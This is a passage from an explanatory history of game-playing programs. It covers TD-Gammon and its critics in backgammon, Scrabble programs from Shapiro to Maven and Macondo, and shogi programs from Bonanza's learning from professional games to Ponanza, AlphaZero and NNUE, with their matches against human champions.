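Errors also tend to cancel when moves are compared. TD-Gammon's equity estimates were often wrong by a tenth of a point or more, although expert play requires finer distinctions. But the positions it had to compare were all one roll away from the same position, so they looked much alike and had similar errors. If two moves are really worth +0.20 and +0.17, and the network scores them +0.32 and +0.28, it still picks the right one.

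This doesn't help with doubling, where the decision depends on the equity itself. Jay Scott's page *the neural net backgammon programs* (2001) reports Woolsey's finding that TD-Gammon accepted too many doubles in certain positions because it underestimated its risk of losing a gammon. Tesauro had trained the network without the doubling cube and added it afterward by putting the network's estimates into a formula from the 1970s.

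The last reason is that the network learned simple things first. In its first few thousand games, it learned lessons such as "exposed pieces are bad" and "safe points are good". These are linear, meaning a weighted sum of the inputs can express them. Tesauro found that these lessons alone were enough to beat a typical beginner. The network could then learn the exceptions from reasonably sensible games. For example, holding the seventh point is useful for blocking early on but becomes a liability once the other pieces are home.

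Pollack and Blair (1998), in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*, took the argument from the game's nature further. They suspected that backgammon was so well suited to self-play that almost any learning method would work, and tested this with about the crudest one available. Their network had 20 hidden units and 3,980 weights, all starting at zero. At each step, called a generation, they did the following:

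1. Add small random changes to all the champion's weights to make a challenger.
2. Play the two against each other in pairs of games, using the same dice with the sides reversed.
3. If the challenger wins at least three games out of four, move the champion's weights 5% of the way toward the challenger's.

They moved the champion's weights only 5% of the way toward the challenger's because a worse player often wins a short match, and replacing the champion outright would throw away good weights. Later, they required the challenger to win five games out of six, then seven out of eight.

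After 100,000 generations the champion won 40% of its games against Pubeval, a moderately good program that Tesauro had released as a benchmark. The researchers' best network won about 45%. They considered this similar to Tesauro's original 1992 results and concluded that temporal difference learning, though helpful, was "not essential" to his success. They gave more credit to self-play, which always supplies an opponent of the right strength, and to how often the lead changes in backgammon. When copies of their final network played each other, each side's chance of winning typically stayed between 15% and 85% until the two sides' pieces had passed each other, so almost every move had consequences the network could learn from.

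Tesauro disagreed and had the numbers to support it. In Tesauro (1998), in *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"*, he ran his 1992 networks against Pubeval for 10,000 games each:

| Network | Wins against Pubeval |
|---|---|
| Hill-climbing, 20 hidden units | 40–45% |
| Temporal difference, 10 hidden units | 50.7% |
| Temporal difference, 20 hidden units | 55.7% |
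| Temporal difference, 40 hidden units | 60.2% |

Tesauro estimated that the gap between the two 20-unit networks was worth 400 to 550 rating points on an Internet backgammon server, about the difference between an average player and a world-class one. Pubeval uses only linear functions, so a network that had learned anything more should have been able to beat it. When he repeated the hill-climbing experiment, his best network reached 41% against Pubeval. Its weights were still so small when it stopped improving that the whole network behaved like a linear function.

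Tesauro's benchmark shows that the two methods did not produce players of similar strength. But the experiment is still good evidence for part of his own explanation. If random changes and short matches are enough to find a decent linear evaluation, then that first stage must be easy, in large part because of the game itself. Going beyond it seems to need a method that can work out which weights to change and in which direction.

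Results in other games also suggest that backgammon was unusually well suited to learning from self-play. Scott wrote in 2001 that attempts to match TD-Gammon's success in chess and Go had been discouraging. Tesauro had expected such trouble because the value of a chess piece depends heavily on the other pieces. He also thought that games without dice would need an artificial source of randomness. AlphaZero later mastered both games through self-play, but it used far more computing power, searched at every move and added random variation to its choices.

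### How the program changed human openings

For about 30 years, experts had agreed that a player who opened with a 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 should use the 1 to move a piece from the sixth point to the fifth, a play called slotting. The piece is alone there, and 15 of the opponent's 36 rolls will hit it. If it isn't hit, the player can cover it on the next turn and hold one of the best points on the board.

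In 1992 Robertie published an article that included a TD-Gammon analysis of these rolls. The analysis showed that slotting was worse than splitting, which means using the 1 to separate the two pieces furthest from home. A few top players tried splitting and did well in tournaments. By 1995, according to Tesauro, splitting had almost entirely replaced slotting.

He also describes a position from the final of the 1988 World Cup, in which Joe Sylvester, then the highest-rated player in the world, rolled a double four. Three world-class commentators approved of his move, but TD-Gammon rated a move that nobody had considered nearly a tenth of a point higher. This is somewhat circular, because the program checked its own choice by playing out both positions itself. Playing them to the end thousands of times removes much of the error in a single estimate, but not the effect of errors the program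 repeats throughout the games. Some of the new consensus did prove too sweeping, and by 2006 slotting had returned as an option for 2-1.

Programs also changed players' opinions of Davis. In the late 1970s and early 1980s, many players attributed his tournament wins to luck because he didn't follow the fashionable style. According to the Gammon Press, when the programs JellyFish and Snowie arrived, these players began to see that he had been right.

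### Later programs and the date of superiority

Pollack and Blair report that IBM kept TD-Gammon's weights as a trade secret, apart from using them to help sell its OS/2 operating system. The published method was enough for other programmers to build their own programs. JellyFish, which appeared in 1994, and Snowie, which appeared in 1998, were both neural networks inspired by TD-Gammon. Woolsey noticed that TD-Gammon was better at long blocking battles, while JellyFish tended to attack and was better at it.

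People disagreed about whether any of these programs had passed the best humans. In January 2001 Scott called the top programs world-class but treated one "unquestionably stronger than any human" as still to come, though he saw no large obstacles. Tesauro wrote in *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) that TD-Gammon with a shallow search surpassed even the best players, and that at least two other neural network programs appeared to be superhuman. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Scott was writing about proven superiority and Tesauro about playing strength.

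Programs have kept the same basic design since then. GNU Backgammon, a free program written by volunteers, and eXtreme Gammon, a commercial one from 2009, both combine neural networks with a search of a few plies. Tournament players now use eXtreme Gammon to grade their own moves, which suggests they think it plays better than they do. In 2022 DeepMind's Stochastic MuZero matched or exceeded the best earlier programs. It learned to predict the effects of moves and dice, and used those predictions instead of the rules to look ahead.

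The date when programs lastingly surpassed the best humans is therefore less certain than in Othello, where one match made it clear. Analysis of the 1998 games suggests that TD-Gammon was already making smaller errors than one of the best humans, but it lost that match, and its handling of the doubling cube was still unreliable. The best single date is about 2002, when TD-Gammon's author could point to several independently written programs at that level, although nobody had yet staged a match long enough to show the difference in the score. That date is 23 years after BKG beat Villa and about 28 years after Berliner began.

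## Scrabble: finding every word and simulating the replies

A Scrabble program has to allow for luck, as a backgammon program does, and it can't see the opponent's tiles. But it can store the whole dictionary, which tournament players have to memorize, and the other five games don't offer programs this advantage. Only about a dozen people had learned every word, according to *For him, Scrabble is a science* (Baker, 2007), a newspaper profile of a Scrabble programmer.

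### The first programs

*A Scrabble Crossword Game-Playing Program* (Shapiro and Smith, 1977) described the first documented Scrabble program. The program indexed words by their letters in a fixed order instead of by spelling, so one search could find every word a set of tiles would make. The order began with Q, Z and X, so the search found high-scoring words first.

In Shapiro's 1979 follow-up, *A SCRABBLE Crossword Game Playing Program*, one version of the program had a vocabulary of about 1,500 words and another had 2,126, roughly 2% of the words a tournament player may use. To save time, the programs looked only at promising places on the board and took the first play worth at least a set number of points. Shapiro judged that they played at approximately human level, but his results include only two human opponents, identified by their initials. The programs exchanged tiles much more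 often than people did, partly because of their small vocabularies.

By 1983 a commercial program called Monty had 44,000 words and took about two minutes per move. Appel and Jacobson reported in *The World's Fastest Scrabble* (1988) that experts who reviewed it found it fairly challenging but beat it consistently.

### Finding every legal move

Andrew Appel and Guy Jacobson had written a much faster program in 1983. It started from the places on the board where a new word could connect and built words there one letter at a time, instead of going through the dictionary looking for words that might fit.

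To do this it needed a compact dictionary that showed which letters could come next. Suppose the dictionary held only these words: CAR, CARS, CAT, CATS, EAR, EARS, EAT, EATS, DO, DOG, DOGS and DONE. A word graph stores them as paths from a common starting point, and paths merge wherever the possible endings are the same. C and E lead to the same point because the same endings can follow either. CAR, CAT, EAR, EAT and DOG also meet at one point, since each can stop there or take an S. In the full dictionary, merging reduced the number of points from 117,150 to 19,853. The graph took up 175 kilobytes, compared with about 780 for a plain list, so it fitted in the memory of a modest computer.

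Suppose the board holds only the word ABLE, and a player with the tiles A, C, E and R wants to play down the column just to its right. One possible play is CARE:

```
. . . . C
. . . . A
A B L E R
. . . . E
```

The program finds it as follows:

1. It marks the anchor squares, which are the empty squares next to a tile. Every new word must cover at least one. This column has a single anchor, the square after the E of ABLE.
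2. It works out the cross-checks, the letters that would form a legal word in the other direction. Of the four tiles, only R can go on the anchor, because it makes ABLER. The other squares in the column have no neighbors, so any letter can go there.
3. It builds possible beginnings in the squares above the anchor by following the word graph with the tiles on the rack. These include C, CA, EA and no letters at all.
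4. It extends each beginning downward through the anchor. It places a letter only if the graph allows it next, the rack holds it and the cross-check permits it. From CA it can place R and record CAR, then add E and record CARE. Starting with no letters above the anchor, it can find RACE.

The program repeats this for every anchor in every row and column. The search never reaches most words in the dictionary, because it abandons a path as soon as no tile fits. With a dictionary of 94,240 words, the program took one or two seconds to find every legal move, about 450 per turn.

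Some of this work is wasted. The program might begin with CR, as in CREAM, which uses its one R and leaves it nothing to put on the anchor. Gordon (1994), in *A Faster Scrabble Move Generation Algorithm*, avoided much of this waste by starting on the anchor. His graph stores each word once for every letter in it. One of the four paths for CARE runs R, A, C, then a marker that means "turn around", then E. The program places the R first, where it has the fewest choices, then adds the letters above it and finally the one below. The graph was nearly five times as large, but it cut the average time per move over 1,000 test games from 1.15 seconds to 0.49.

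### Why the highest score isn't enough

Appel and Jacobson's program always played the highest-scoring move, and decisively beat almost everyone it faced. That puts the second marker, a program that beats ordinary players, between 1983 and 1988. In a sample game it beat Jacobson by 457 to 379, though it finished with an F and an M it couldn't play. Gordon wrote that such a program, despite knowing every word, would win fewer than half its games against experts.

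Experts also think about the tiles they keep. Brian Sheppard, who started work on a program called Maven in 1986, wrote its evaluation as

value = score + rack + position

The rack term is the value of the tiles left after the move. Sheppard didn't know any expert players, so he had the program play itself and adjusted the value of each holding according to how well the player who kept it did afterward. He says that a single day of this took the evaluation from no knowledge to beyond the level of the human champions of the time. There was no computerized dictionary he could use, so he typed one in over several months. His first draft left out 2% of the words and misspelled another 1%.

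One game from 1998 shows how the formula works. Maven opened with A, C, N, T, V, Y and Z. It could play ZANY for 32 points and keep C, T and V, or CAVY for 24 and keep N, T and Z. Suppose, for illustration, that keeping C, T and V is worth −8, because they rarely combine into long words, and keeping N, T and Z is worth +3. ZANY then comes to 24 and CAVY to 27, so CAVY is better despite its lower score, and Maven played it.

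Sheppard mostly left out the position term. An opening for a high score is available to both players, so he reasoned that its effects largely cancel. The main exception was easy access to a triple-word square, and even that was usually worth less than three points. Experts had told him that a player must adjust to the score and decide when to open or block the board. He concluded that these decisions might matter, but far less than scoring points and keeping good tiles.

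### Simulating the replies

Fixed values can't take account of everything on a particular board, so Maven also used simulation. For most of the game it chose a move like this:

1. Pick a short list of candidates from the 700 or so legal moves. One routine chose moves with the best total of score and rack value. Later in the game, others added moves that scored the most points immediately or made it hard for the opponent to use all seven tiles. Each routine supplied up to ten moves, and the combined list usually had 20 to 30.
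2. Deal the opponent a possible rack from the tiles not yet seen.
3. Play each candidate on the board and continue for a few plies.
4. Repeat with new racks, about 1,000 times in all, and choose the candidate with the best average difference in points.

The simulations typically ran three plies, though Pena (1999), in *Scrabble*, gives a range of two to four. Pena also explains that Maven gave its simulated opponent better racks than random draws would, because strong players keep useful tiles. In each trial, Maven played out all the candidate moves against the same rack, so a lucky draw for the opponent counted against all of them.

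Appel and Jacobson had proposed a simple version of this in 1988, with a few random racks and a two-ply search. Sheppard tentatively claims that Maven was the first program to use the method for playing games. Programmers discovered it independently in backgammon, bridge and poker.

The pre-endgame began when nine or fewer tiles remained in the bag. With at most 16 tiles unseen, Maven could continue each trial to the end of the game. It also used an extra routine, which Sheppard spent years tuning, to suggest candidate moves.

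When the bag is empty, each player can work out the other's tiles by elimination, and no luck or hidden information remains. Alpha-beta search can then in principle find the best move, but an endgame starts with about 200 legal moves. Maven took roughly a second to generate the moves for one position, so it had time to examine only about 120 positions. The highest-scoring moves can also be terrible. If the opponent cannot play the Q, it may be best to play one tile at a time, scoring on every turn, and then collect 20 points for the unplayed Q.

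Sheppard turned to B*, a search method by Hans Berliner, who wrote the backgammon program BKG. B* gives each move a range of possible values and looks deeper only to narrow the ranges that affect the choice. It can stop once one move's worst case is at least as good as every other move's best case. If one play will gain at least 12 points and no other can gain more than 11, the program doesn't need exact values for any of them. Sheppard's *Endgame Play in Scrabble* describes the result as almost perfect play.

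### Maven against people

| Date | Opponent | Maven won | Maven lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 1986 | Tournament with a strong field | 8 | 2 |
| 1997 | Adam Logan | 0 | 2 |
| March 1998 | Joel Sherman and Matt Graham, playing as a team | 6 | 3 |
| July 1998 | Adam Logan | 9 | 5 |

Maven came second on a tie-break in the 1986 tournament. Logan was one of the best players in North America, Sherman was the world champion, and Graham was the runner-up. The March 1998 match therefore gives the best date for the third marker, a first win over a reigning champion, although it isn't clear whether playing as a team helped or hindered Sherman and Graham.

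In the twelfth game against Logan in July 1998, Maven was 85 points behind with six tiles left in the bag. It could use its X to make GOX for 36 points or AX for 25. Both plays used only the X and left the same rack, so AX could be the better play only because of its effect on the board. Maven played AX. Two turns later, when it was 98 points behind, it used all seven of its tiles to make MOUTHPART, which won the game 440 to 438.

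Analysis of the July match put Maven's mistakes at an average of nine points per game and Logan's at 40. Maven lost 123 points over the 14 games: 69 by failing to exchange or hold back tiles in the hope of a big play on the next turn, 48 through programming errors (which Sheppard corrected) and 6 through smaller mistakes. These estimates are more informative than the score because they largely exclude luck in drawing tiles. But they depend on knowing the best move, and the best available way to find that was probably a simulation much like Maven's own.

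A 31-point advantage is small compared with how much Scrabble scores vary from game to game. *Beyond Leave Tables*, a 2025 post by the developer of the Scrabble engine Macondo, gives standard deviations of 61 and 70 points for the scores of two strong programs over a large series of games. If the two scores vary independently, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 93 points. A player with a 31-point advantage would then win about 63% of games, close to Maven's nine out of 14.

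### 1998 or 2006

Soon after the second Logan match, Sheppard wrote that Maven was far stronger than any human and invited anyone who disagreed to play it. Three years later, nobody had accepted. Sheppard (2002) repeated the claim in a journal article, *World-championship-caliber Scrabble*, writing that programs had passed the strongest players and that Maven was the first to show it against people. Yet the commonly cited table of champion years lists 2006, when Quackle beat David Boys three games to two.

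Quackle is an open-source program whose main designers included MIT students. Like Maven, it combines rack values with simulation. Boys had earned his place in the Toronto match by finishing ahead of about 100 other players over 18 rounds, according to Time. So he was in good form, but he had won his world title eleven years earlier.

The choice of 2006 probably has more to do with publicity than playing strength. WESPA's *Human vs Computer, Mark II* (2011), a notice from an international Scrabble association, calls the Toronto event the first Human vs Computer Showdown and says it attracted great media interest. The same month, Jim Kramer, the U.S. Open champion, played a commercial program for $10,000 in front of an audience. According to The Seattle Times' *Scrabble* (2006), he wore headphones and sat in a plywood booth while a guard stood outside, handcuffed to a briefcase of cash.

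In 2006, leading players did not accept that programs were better. One of them, Marlon Hill, told Baker that Quackle "wouldn't even be close to being the best Scrabble player". Sherman, who had been on the losing team against Maven, estimated that he beat Quackle half the time. He also thought simulating ahead early in the game was a waste of time because so much depended on the draw. Neither gave a record of games. Sherman may have been Quackle's equal, but a human who wins 37% of the time could easily think the contest was even.

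A rematch in 2011 was inconclusive. Chew (2011), an organizer's page for that year's Toronto tournament, records that Quackle became the first program to earn a tournament rating and then played four games against Logan, who had finished first among the humans. Quackle won the first two games and Logan the last two, with Quackle scoring 28 more points overall.

If the champion year is when programs started beating top experts, 2006 is at least eight years too late. For lasting superiority, 1998 is also a better date than 2006, but the evidence for it is the estimates of mistakes and Sheppard's unanswered challenge, because none of the matches was long enough to rule out luck. With 1977 as the start and 1998 as the end, the crossing took 21 years.

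### Macondo and the room for improvement

Macondo's author started its endgame solver because of a loss at the 2019 North American championship. He was 51 points behind an opponent who was stuck with the Q, and he lost by nine. He couldn't get a clear answer from Quackle about whether he could have won. He considered B* but couldn't see how it would handle everything he needed, and Sheppard's own thesis reported that B* failed in some endgames. His 2023 post, *Exhaustively solving Scrabble endgames using chess programming techniques*, describes what he did instead.

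Macondo uses alpha-beta search, which had been too slow for Maven. Like the Othello program Edax, it searches several times, going deeper each time. It also stores positions so it doesn't search them again when the same moves occur in a different order. This made solving difficult endgames as much as 10 to 20 times faster, and running several searches at once made it up to three times faster again. Earlier versions had needed many hours for the 2019 endgame and could run out of memory before finishing, but the new one found the best line in four and a half minutes. Even with that line, the author would have lost 456 to 453, though confirming this took a somewhat deeper search.

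The rest of the game is harder to improve, as Macondo's two main players suggest. HastyBot uses only the score and the rack value, which is derived from billions of games of self-play. It makes obvious mistakes in the endgame and opens dangerous lanes when it is ahead. Even so, its author thinks only "maybe a few dozen players in the entire world" would beat it over 100 games. BestBot adds simulation and exact solutions near the end. It is millions of times slower, taking minutes over some moves, but wins only 59 to 60% of its games against HastyBot. Under the Elo formula, 60% corresponds to a lead of about 70 points.

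These results give some support to Sheppard's claim. If only a few dozen people can beat the simple formula, a program that adds good simulation to it should play better than nearly all of those people. Maven had such a simulation in 1998, though its rack values were probably less accurate than HastyBot's.

BestBot's simulations are also known to repeat HastyBot's mistakes, because they use HastyBot to choose the moves for both sides. When BestBot is behind on a closed board, for example, its simulations may have the opponent open a lane that no sensible player would open, so BestBot may fail to open one itself.

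In 2025 the author tried to replace the formula with a neural network. The network received the board, the rack, the unseen tiles, the scores and the move under consideration, and learned to predict the winner from millions of games played by programs. It used these predictions to choose among HastyBot's 15 top-rated moves. The first version failed badly. With the letters of ZYMURGY on its opening rack, it rated GYM for 18 points above ZYMURGY for 120. After many changes, the best version won 51.7% of 255,626 games against HastyBot.

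That version averaged about 11 fewer points per game than HastyBot but won more often. In one position, the network was ahead by 139 to 107 and played DUNG, which kept the board tighter and left better tiles. HastyBot would have played GUNNED, which opened several lanes for the opponent. The experts who told Sheppard that the score and the shape of the board mattered were right, but he was also right that the effect was small. At least in this network, learning to allow for them added fewer than two wins per hundred games.

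BestBot shows there is more to gain than that, but nobody has measured how far it is from perfect play. Its author doesn't expect any program to become unbeatable, because even the best human player loses about a quarter of their games.

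## Shogi: learning from professional games

A shogi program has to look many moves ahead, whereas a Scrabble program can play well with a simple formula and no search. Shogi is also harder to search than chess. Shogi programs improved slowly for thirty years, until a chemist working in his spare time found a way to set millions of evaluation weights from professional games.

### Why shogi is harder to search than chess

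A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves. A shogi position usually has 80 to 120, according to *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), because players can place pieces they have captured on almost any empty square, a move called a drop. With perfect move ordering, an eight-ply alpha-beta search scores about 3 million positions in chess and about 143 million in shogi with 92 legal moves per turn.

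Drops cause other problems too. *Large-Scale Optimization for Evaluation Functions with Minimax Search* (Hoki and Kaneko, 2014) points out that shogi has no endgame databases because the pieces never leave the game. It adds that counting pieces is a poorer guide than in chess, especially near the end, when a player may give up a rook to reach the enemy king one move sooner. The strength of a shogi program therefore depends more on the rest of its evaluation.

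The exact placement of the pieces also matters more. Igami (2017) explains in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* that four of the eight kinds of piece can move only one square at a time, so a piece on the wrong square may take too long to get where it is needed.

Shogi also has few quiet positions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program kept searching until no capture was pending. In shogi, a player can return a captured piece to the board on the next move and give check, so the position is much less settled when an exchange ends. A shogi program often has to stop searching and score a position while both kings are under attack.

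### Thirty years of amateur play

Takenobu Takizawa (2024) writes in *Contemporary Computer Shogi (May 2024)* that he and a research group developed the first shogi program in late 1974. (He is not the Takizawa who solved Othello.) Weaker amateurs hold kyu grades and stronger ones hold dan grades. Programs of the 1980s still played at kyu level, took a long time to move and often made moves for no apparent reason. The best programs reached dan level, the standard of a good club player, during the 1990s. That is the best available date for the second marker, a program that beats ordinary players, though nobody seems to have recorded a particular event.

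Programs surpassed people much earlier at one part of the game, finding forced checkmates. In a mating problem, the attacker must give check with every move and the defender must escape each check, so both sides have few choices and a program can search very deeply. In 1997 a program by Masahiro Seo solved Microcosmos, a composed problem in which the mate takes 1,525 moves. But this skill is only useful to a player who has already reached an attacking position.

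Exhibition games show how far behind professionals the programs were in everything else. In shogi, the stronger player can give a handicap by starting without certain pieces. In 2003 a program beat a professional who played without his rook and bishop. Programs won the next two such games with smaller handicaps, first a rook and then a bishop. But in October 2005 Toshiyuki Moriuchi, the Meijin titleholder, played without his bishop against YSS, a leading program, and won.

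### How Bonanza learned

Kunihito Hoki wrote the shogi program Bonanza while he was a chemist at the University of Toronto. He released it in 2005, and in May 2006 it won the World Computer Shogi Championship, the main tournament for programs. Until then, programmers had mostly set their evaluation weights by hand, as IBM's engineers did for the 8,150 weights of the chess program Deep Blue, but Hoki wanted far more weights than anyone could set that way.

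The evaluation is a sum of table entries, like Logistello's in Othello. In the version that Hoki and Kaneko describe, the tables contain:

- 13 values for the kinds of piece, counting promoted pieces separately;
- 60,876 weights for the placement of a king and one other piece;
- 2.4 million weights for both kings and one other piece;
- 44.2 million weights for a king and two other pieces.

One entry in the last table might cover a king with two gold generals, which are defensive pieces, on particular squares nearby. The program can therefore learn the value of a whole defensive formation. At most 2,800 of these weights apply in any one position.

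Michael Buro had fitted Logistello's weights to the results of games. Hoki and Kaneko knew of no decent evaluation for shogi or chess that anyone had produced that way. Hoki instead fitted the weights to the moves that professionals chose. If a professional played one move out of 80, the program should score the position after that move above the positions after the other 79. The method looks for weights that make this total as small as possible:

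J = Σ Σ T( s(d) − s(m) ), where T(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(ax))

- The first sum covers all the training positions, and the second covers every legal move m that the professional rejected.
- d is the move the professional played.
- s is the score that a short search gives a move with the current weights.
- a is a constant, 0.0273.

T is close to 0 if the professional's move scores far above the other move, one half if they score the same, and close to 1 if it scores far below. J is therefore roughly the number of rejected moves that the program scores above the professional's choice. A plain count would jump whenever two moves swapped rank, and T smooths those jumps so that the program can calculate which way to adjust each weight.

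Suppose a professional captures a lance when they could have captured a knight or made a quiet move. In one of their tests, Hoki and Kaneko valued a lance at 273 and a knight at 318. A capture counts double, because one player loses the piece and the other gains it. If the positions are otherwise equal, taking the lance scores 546, taking the knight 636 and the quiet move 0. Taking the lance scores 90 less than taking the knight, so the knight capture adds T(−90), or 0.92, to the total, while the quiet move adds almost nothing.

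The professional probably had a reason for leaving the knight, such as the safety of the king. Suppose that over many rounds the program lowers the weights for the king formation that taking the knight produces, until that move scores 516. The difference is now +30, T(30) is 0.31, and the program would choose the lance, as the professional did. Other positions in which professionals avoided the same formation also push those weights down.

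Each round of training goes like this:

1. Search every legal move in every training position. The search is one ply deep but continues through any captures.
2. For each weight, work out whether raising or lowering it would reduce the total.
3. Move the weight one unit in that direction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, 32 times in all, then search again, because the new weights may lead to different lines of play.

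The full training set had 4.5 million moves from 47,566 games, most of them played by professionals. Comparing each move played with the moves rejected in that position gave 368 million comparisons, about 82 per position. Training for 200 rounds took a week on one workstation.

With ten times as many weights as training moves, the program could easily have memorized the games. Hoki and Kaneko therefore penalized every positional weight that differed from zero, so a weight stayed at zero unless there was good evidence in the games for changing it. About 96% of the weights ended at zero. Without the penalty, the program kept getting better at matching its training games, but after about 50 rounds it got worse at predicting moves in new ones. They also fixed the sum of the 13 piece values, because otherwise the program could have reduced the total it was minimizing just by making all the piece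 values larger.

The finished evaluation matched the professional's move 37% of the time in games outside its training set. Many positions have several good moves, so a different move was not necessarily a mistake. The full version won about 80% of its games against a version without the largest table when both searched to the same depth.

### Where the method came from and how it spread

Gerald Tesauro, who wrote TD-Gammon, had published a similar method for learning from experts' choices in 2001, before Hoki, but it was for chess and adjusted fewer than 200 weights. When Hoki and Kaneko tried Tesauro's method on the table of a king and one other piece, the resulting program won at most 19.5% of its games against a reference program, while theirs won 59.4%. The shogi programmers Tomoyuki Kaneko and Yoshimasa Tsuruoka had also used machine learning by 2003 and 2004. Igami reports that shogi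 programmers nevertheless credit Bonanza with introducing machine learning for evaluation.

Other programmers soon copied the method, and Hoki published Bonanza's source code in 2009. GPS Shogi's programmers, who had built their evaluation by hand since 2003, switched to a variant of the method that year and won the championship. From 2009 to 2013, no program with a conventional handmade evaluation finished in the top five.

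The quality of the games mattered. Hoki and Kaneko trained the largest table on amateur games from an Internet site and played the result against the version trained on stronger players' games. It won 33% of the time when trained on the weakest amateurs' games and 42% when trained on the strongest amateurs' games. The weakest players' games worked surprisingly well, but every version had started from smaller tables learned from professionals, so this did not test learning from weak players alone.

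### The matches

| Date | Human side | Program | Humans won | Programs won | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2007 | Akira Watanabe | Bonanza | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| October 2010 | Ichiyo Shimizu | Akara | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| January 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga | Bonkras | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| March–April 2013 | Five professionals | Five programs | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| March–April 2014 | Five professionals | Five programs | 1 | 4 | 0 |
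| March–April 2015 | Five professionals | Five programs | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| April–May 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | Ponanza | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| April–May 2017 | Amahiko Sato | Ponanza | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Watanabe held the Ryuo, one of shogi's two most prestigious titles along with the Meijin. He had prepared by studying Bonanza's older games, and the program was stronger than he expected. Some of its moves looked inferior to him, but he spent time on them in case they were better than they looked. Bonanza resigned after 112 moves. Watanabe said afterward that he could have lost if it had strengthened its defense before starting the final attack. The game made Bonanza look closer to the top players than it was. Two months later it came fourth in the computer championship, and the winner, YSS, then lost to Yukio Kato, a leading amateur. Programs first beat Kato and the reigning amateur Meijin in 2008, in games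 with 15 minutes per player.

Akara beat the women's titleholder Ichiyo Shimizu in 86 moves, though Watanabe thought she had missed plenty of chances to win. Akara combined four programs, Gekisashi, GPS Shogi, Bonanza and YSS, running on 169 computers. Each program voted for a move, and Akara played the one with the most votes, or Gekisashi's choice in a tie. Voting helps if the programs tend to make different mistakes, because a blunder by one is then unlikely to win the vote.

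Yonenaga, a former Meijin, was 68 and retired when he played Bonkras. On his first turn he moved his king, an odd choice meant to take the program out of its stored openings. He had lost a faster game with the same move a few weeks earlier, and he lost this one in 113 moves.

The team matches of 2013 were the first real test against active professionals. Shinichi Sato, the first of them to lose, had been ahead until the middle of the game, according to The Japan Times. The most impressive result was GPS Shogi's win over Hiroyuki Miura, who played in the top division of the professional league. Miura said afterward that he still didn't know where he had gone wrong. GPS Shogi ran on more than 600 computers and searched 280 million positions per second, so some of its strength may have come from hardware.

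The 2014 results make that explanation less convincing. The organizers limited each program to one six-core processor, but the programs did better, winning four games out of five. Ponanza searched about 3 million positions per second, a tenth of its speed the year before, and beat Nobuyuki Yashiki, another player from the top division.

#### Winning by finding a fault

Some of the professionals' best results came from exploiting weaknesses in the programs that had little to do with ordinary play. In 2013 Yasuaki Tsukada was losing to a program called Puella Alpha when he marched his king to the far side of the board. A king there is very hard to catch because most shogi pieces attack mainly forward. The game ended in a draw after 230 moves. Professional games contain few such positions, so a program trained on those games learns little about how to play in them. Hoki had tried to fill this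 gap by also training early versions of Bonanza on 50,000 amateur games from the Internet, but they made the program weaker overall.

Two of the three human wins in 2015 depended on faults in the programs. Takuya Nagase, playing against Selene, gave check by capturing with his bishop but chose not to promote it. Promoting a bishop is almost always better, and Selene's programmer had not allowed for a player declining to. Selene did not respond to the check, which is an illegal move, and lost the game. In the last game, Chikara Akutsu set a known trap for the program AWAKE, which dropped a bishop where he could surround it. AWAKE's programmer resigned after 21 moves.

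The professionals had been able to practice against the programs, which their programmers could no longer change. Finding a repeatable mistake this way takes skill, and the two wins were fair. But they are poor evidence that the professionals were stronger at shogi, because a programmer could have fixed either fault quickly. The programs won two of the other three games.

No later professional won a game in the series. The 2017 match was the first in which a titleholder lost to shogi software. JapanesePod101's *The Showdown Between AI and Shogi Masters* describes it as the first between software and a titleholder, but Watanabe already held a title when he beat Bonanza.

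### Self-play and AlphaZero

Like Tesauro in backgammon, Issei Yamamoto moved from expert games to self-play in shogi. He named his program Ponanza in homage to Bonanza and, as with Bonanza, first had it learn from professional games. From 2014 he had it play against itself to look for better weights. That spring Watanabe wrote that no human could have thought of some of Ponanza's moves, and that he could not tell whether they were the best.

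In May 2017 the program Elmo won the computer championship ahead of a newer version of Ponanza. That December, DeepMind reported that AlphaZero had beaten Elmo in a 100-game match, with 90 wins, eight losses and two draws. That score of 91% corresponds to a lead of about 400 Elo points. AlphaZero used no professional games and started with only the rules and random weights. It passed Elmo's level after about two hours of training and had played 24 million games against itself by the end of training.

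The two programs chose their moves very differently. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that Elmo searched 35 million positions per second and AlphaZero 40,000. AlphaZero used a large neural network to judge each position and decide which moves to explore, and it ran on DeepMind's own chips, designed for that kind of calculation. Its specialized hardware makes it hard to say how much of the margin came from the method. As of March 2018, no other shogi program based on a similar network had come close to the leading ones.

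### A small, fast network

In *EUNN*, Yu Nasu (2018) found a way to use a neural network on an ordinary processor without giving up speed. Nasu notes that the tables Bonanza had made standard, like any plain weighted sum, give an arrangement of three pieces the same value whatever the rest of the board looks like. A neural network avoids this, but the usual ones were far too slow for a program that scores millions of positions per second.

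Nasu called his design NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network". Its inputs are yes-or-no facts, each combining the square of a player's own king with the place of one other piece. Each player's point of view has 125,388 of these inputs. The network turns each set into 256 numbers and passes the combined 512 through two layers of 32 units to produce a single score.

The first layer has 32 million weights, and the later layers have about 17,000 in total. Calculating the first layer from scratch would be slow, but the program rarely has to. Each input that is switched on adds its own list of 256 weights to a running total. When a pawn advances one square, one input switches off and another switches on, so the program subtracts one list and adds another. A full calculation would add 38 lists, one for each piece other than the kings. The program does this for both players' points of view.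 It recalculates a side's total from scratch only when that side's king moves, because the king's square is part of every input on that side.

The small later layers do have to be recalculated each time. Nasu designed them to use 8-bit whole numbers, which a processor can multiply many at a time. Nasu also chose their size so that the program would search as many positions per second as it did with the old tables, which let it keep using alpha-beta search.

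His paper included no test games, and the evidence came from tournaments. YaneuraOu, an open-source program that used NNUE, won the championship in 2019. The programmers of Stockfish, a leading chess program, adopted the design in 2020. Large networks in AlphaZero's style also became competitive once ordinary graphics cards were fast enough. One of these programs, dlshogi, won the championship in 2022 and 2023 but lost the title to an NNUE program in 2024.

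### When programs passed the professionals

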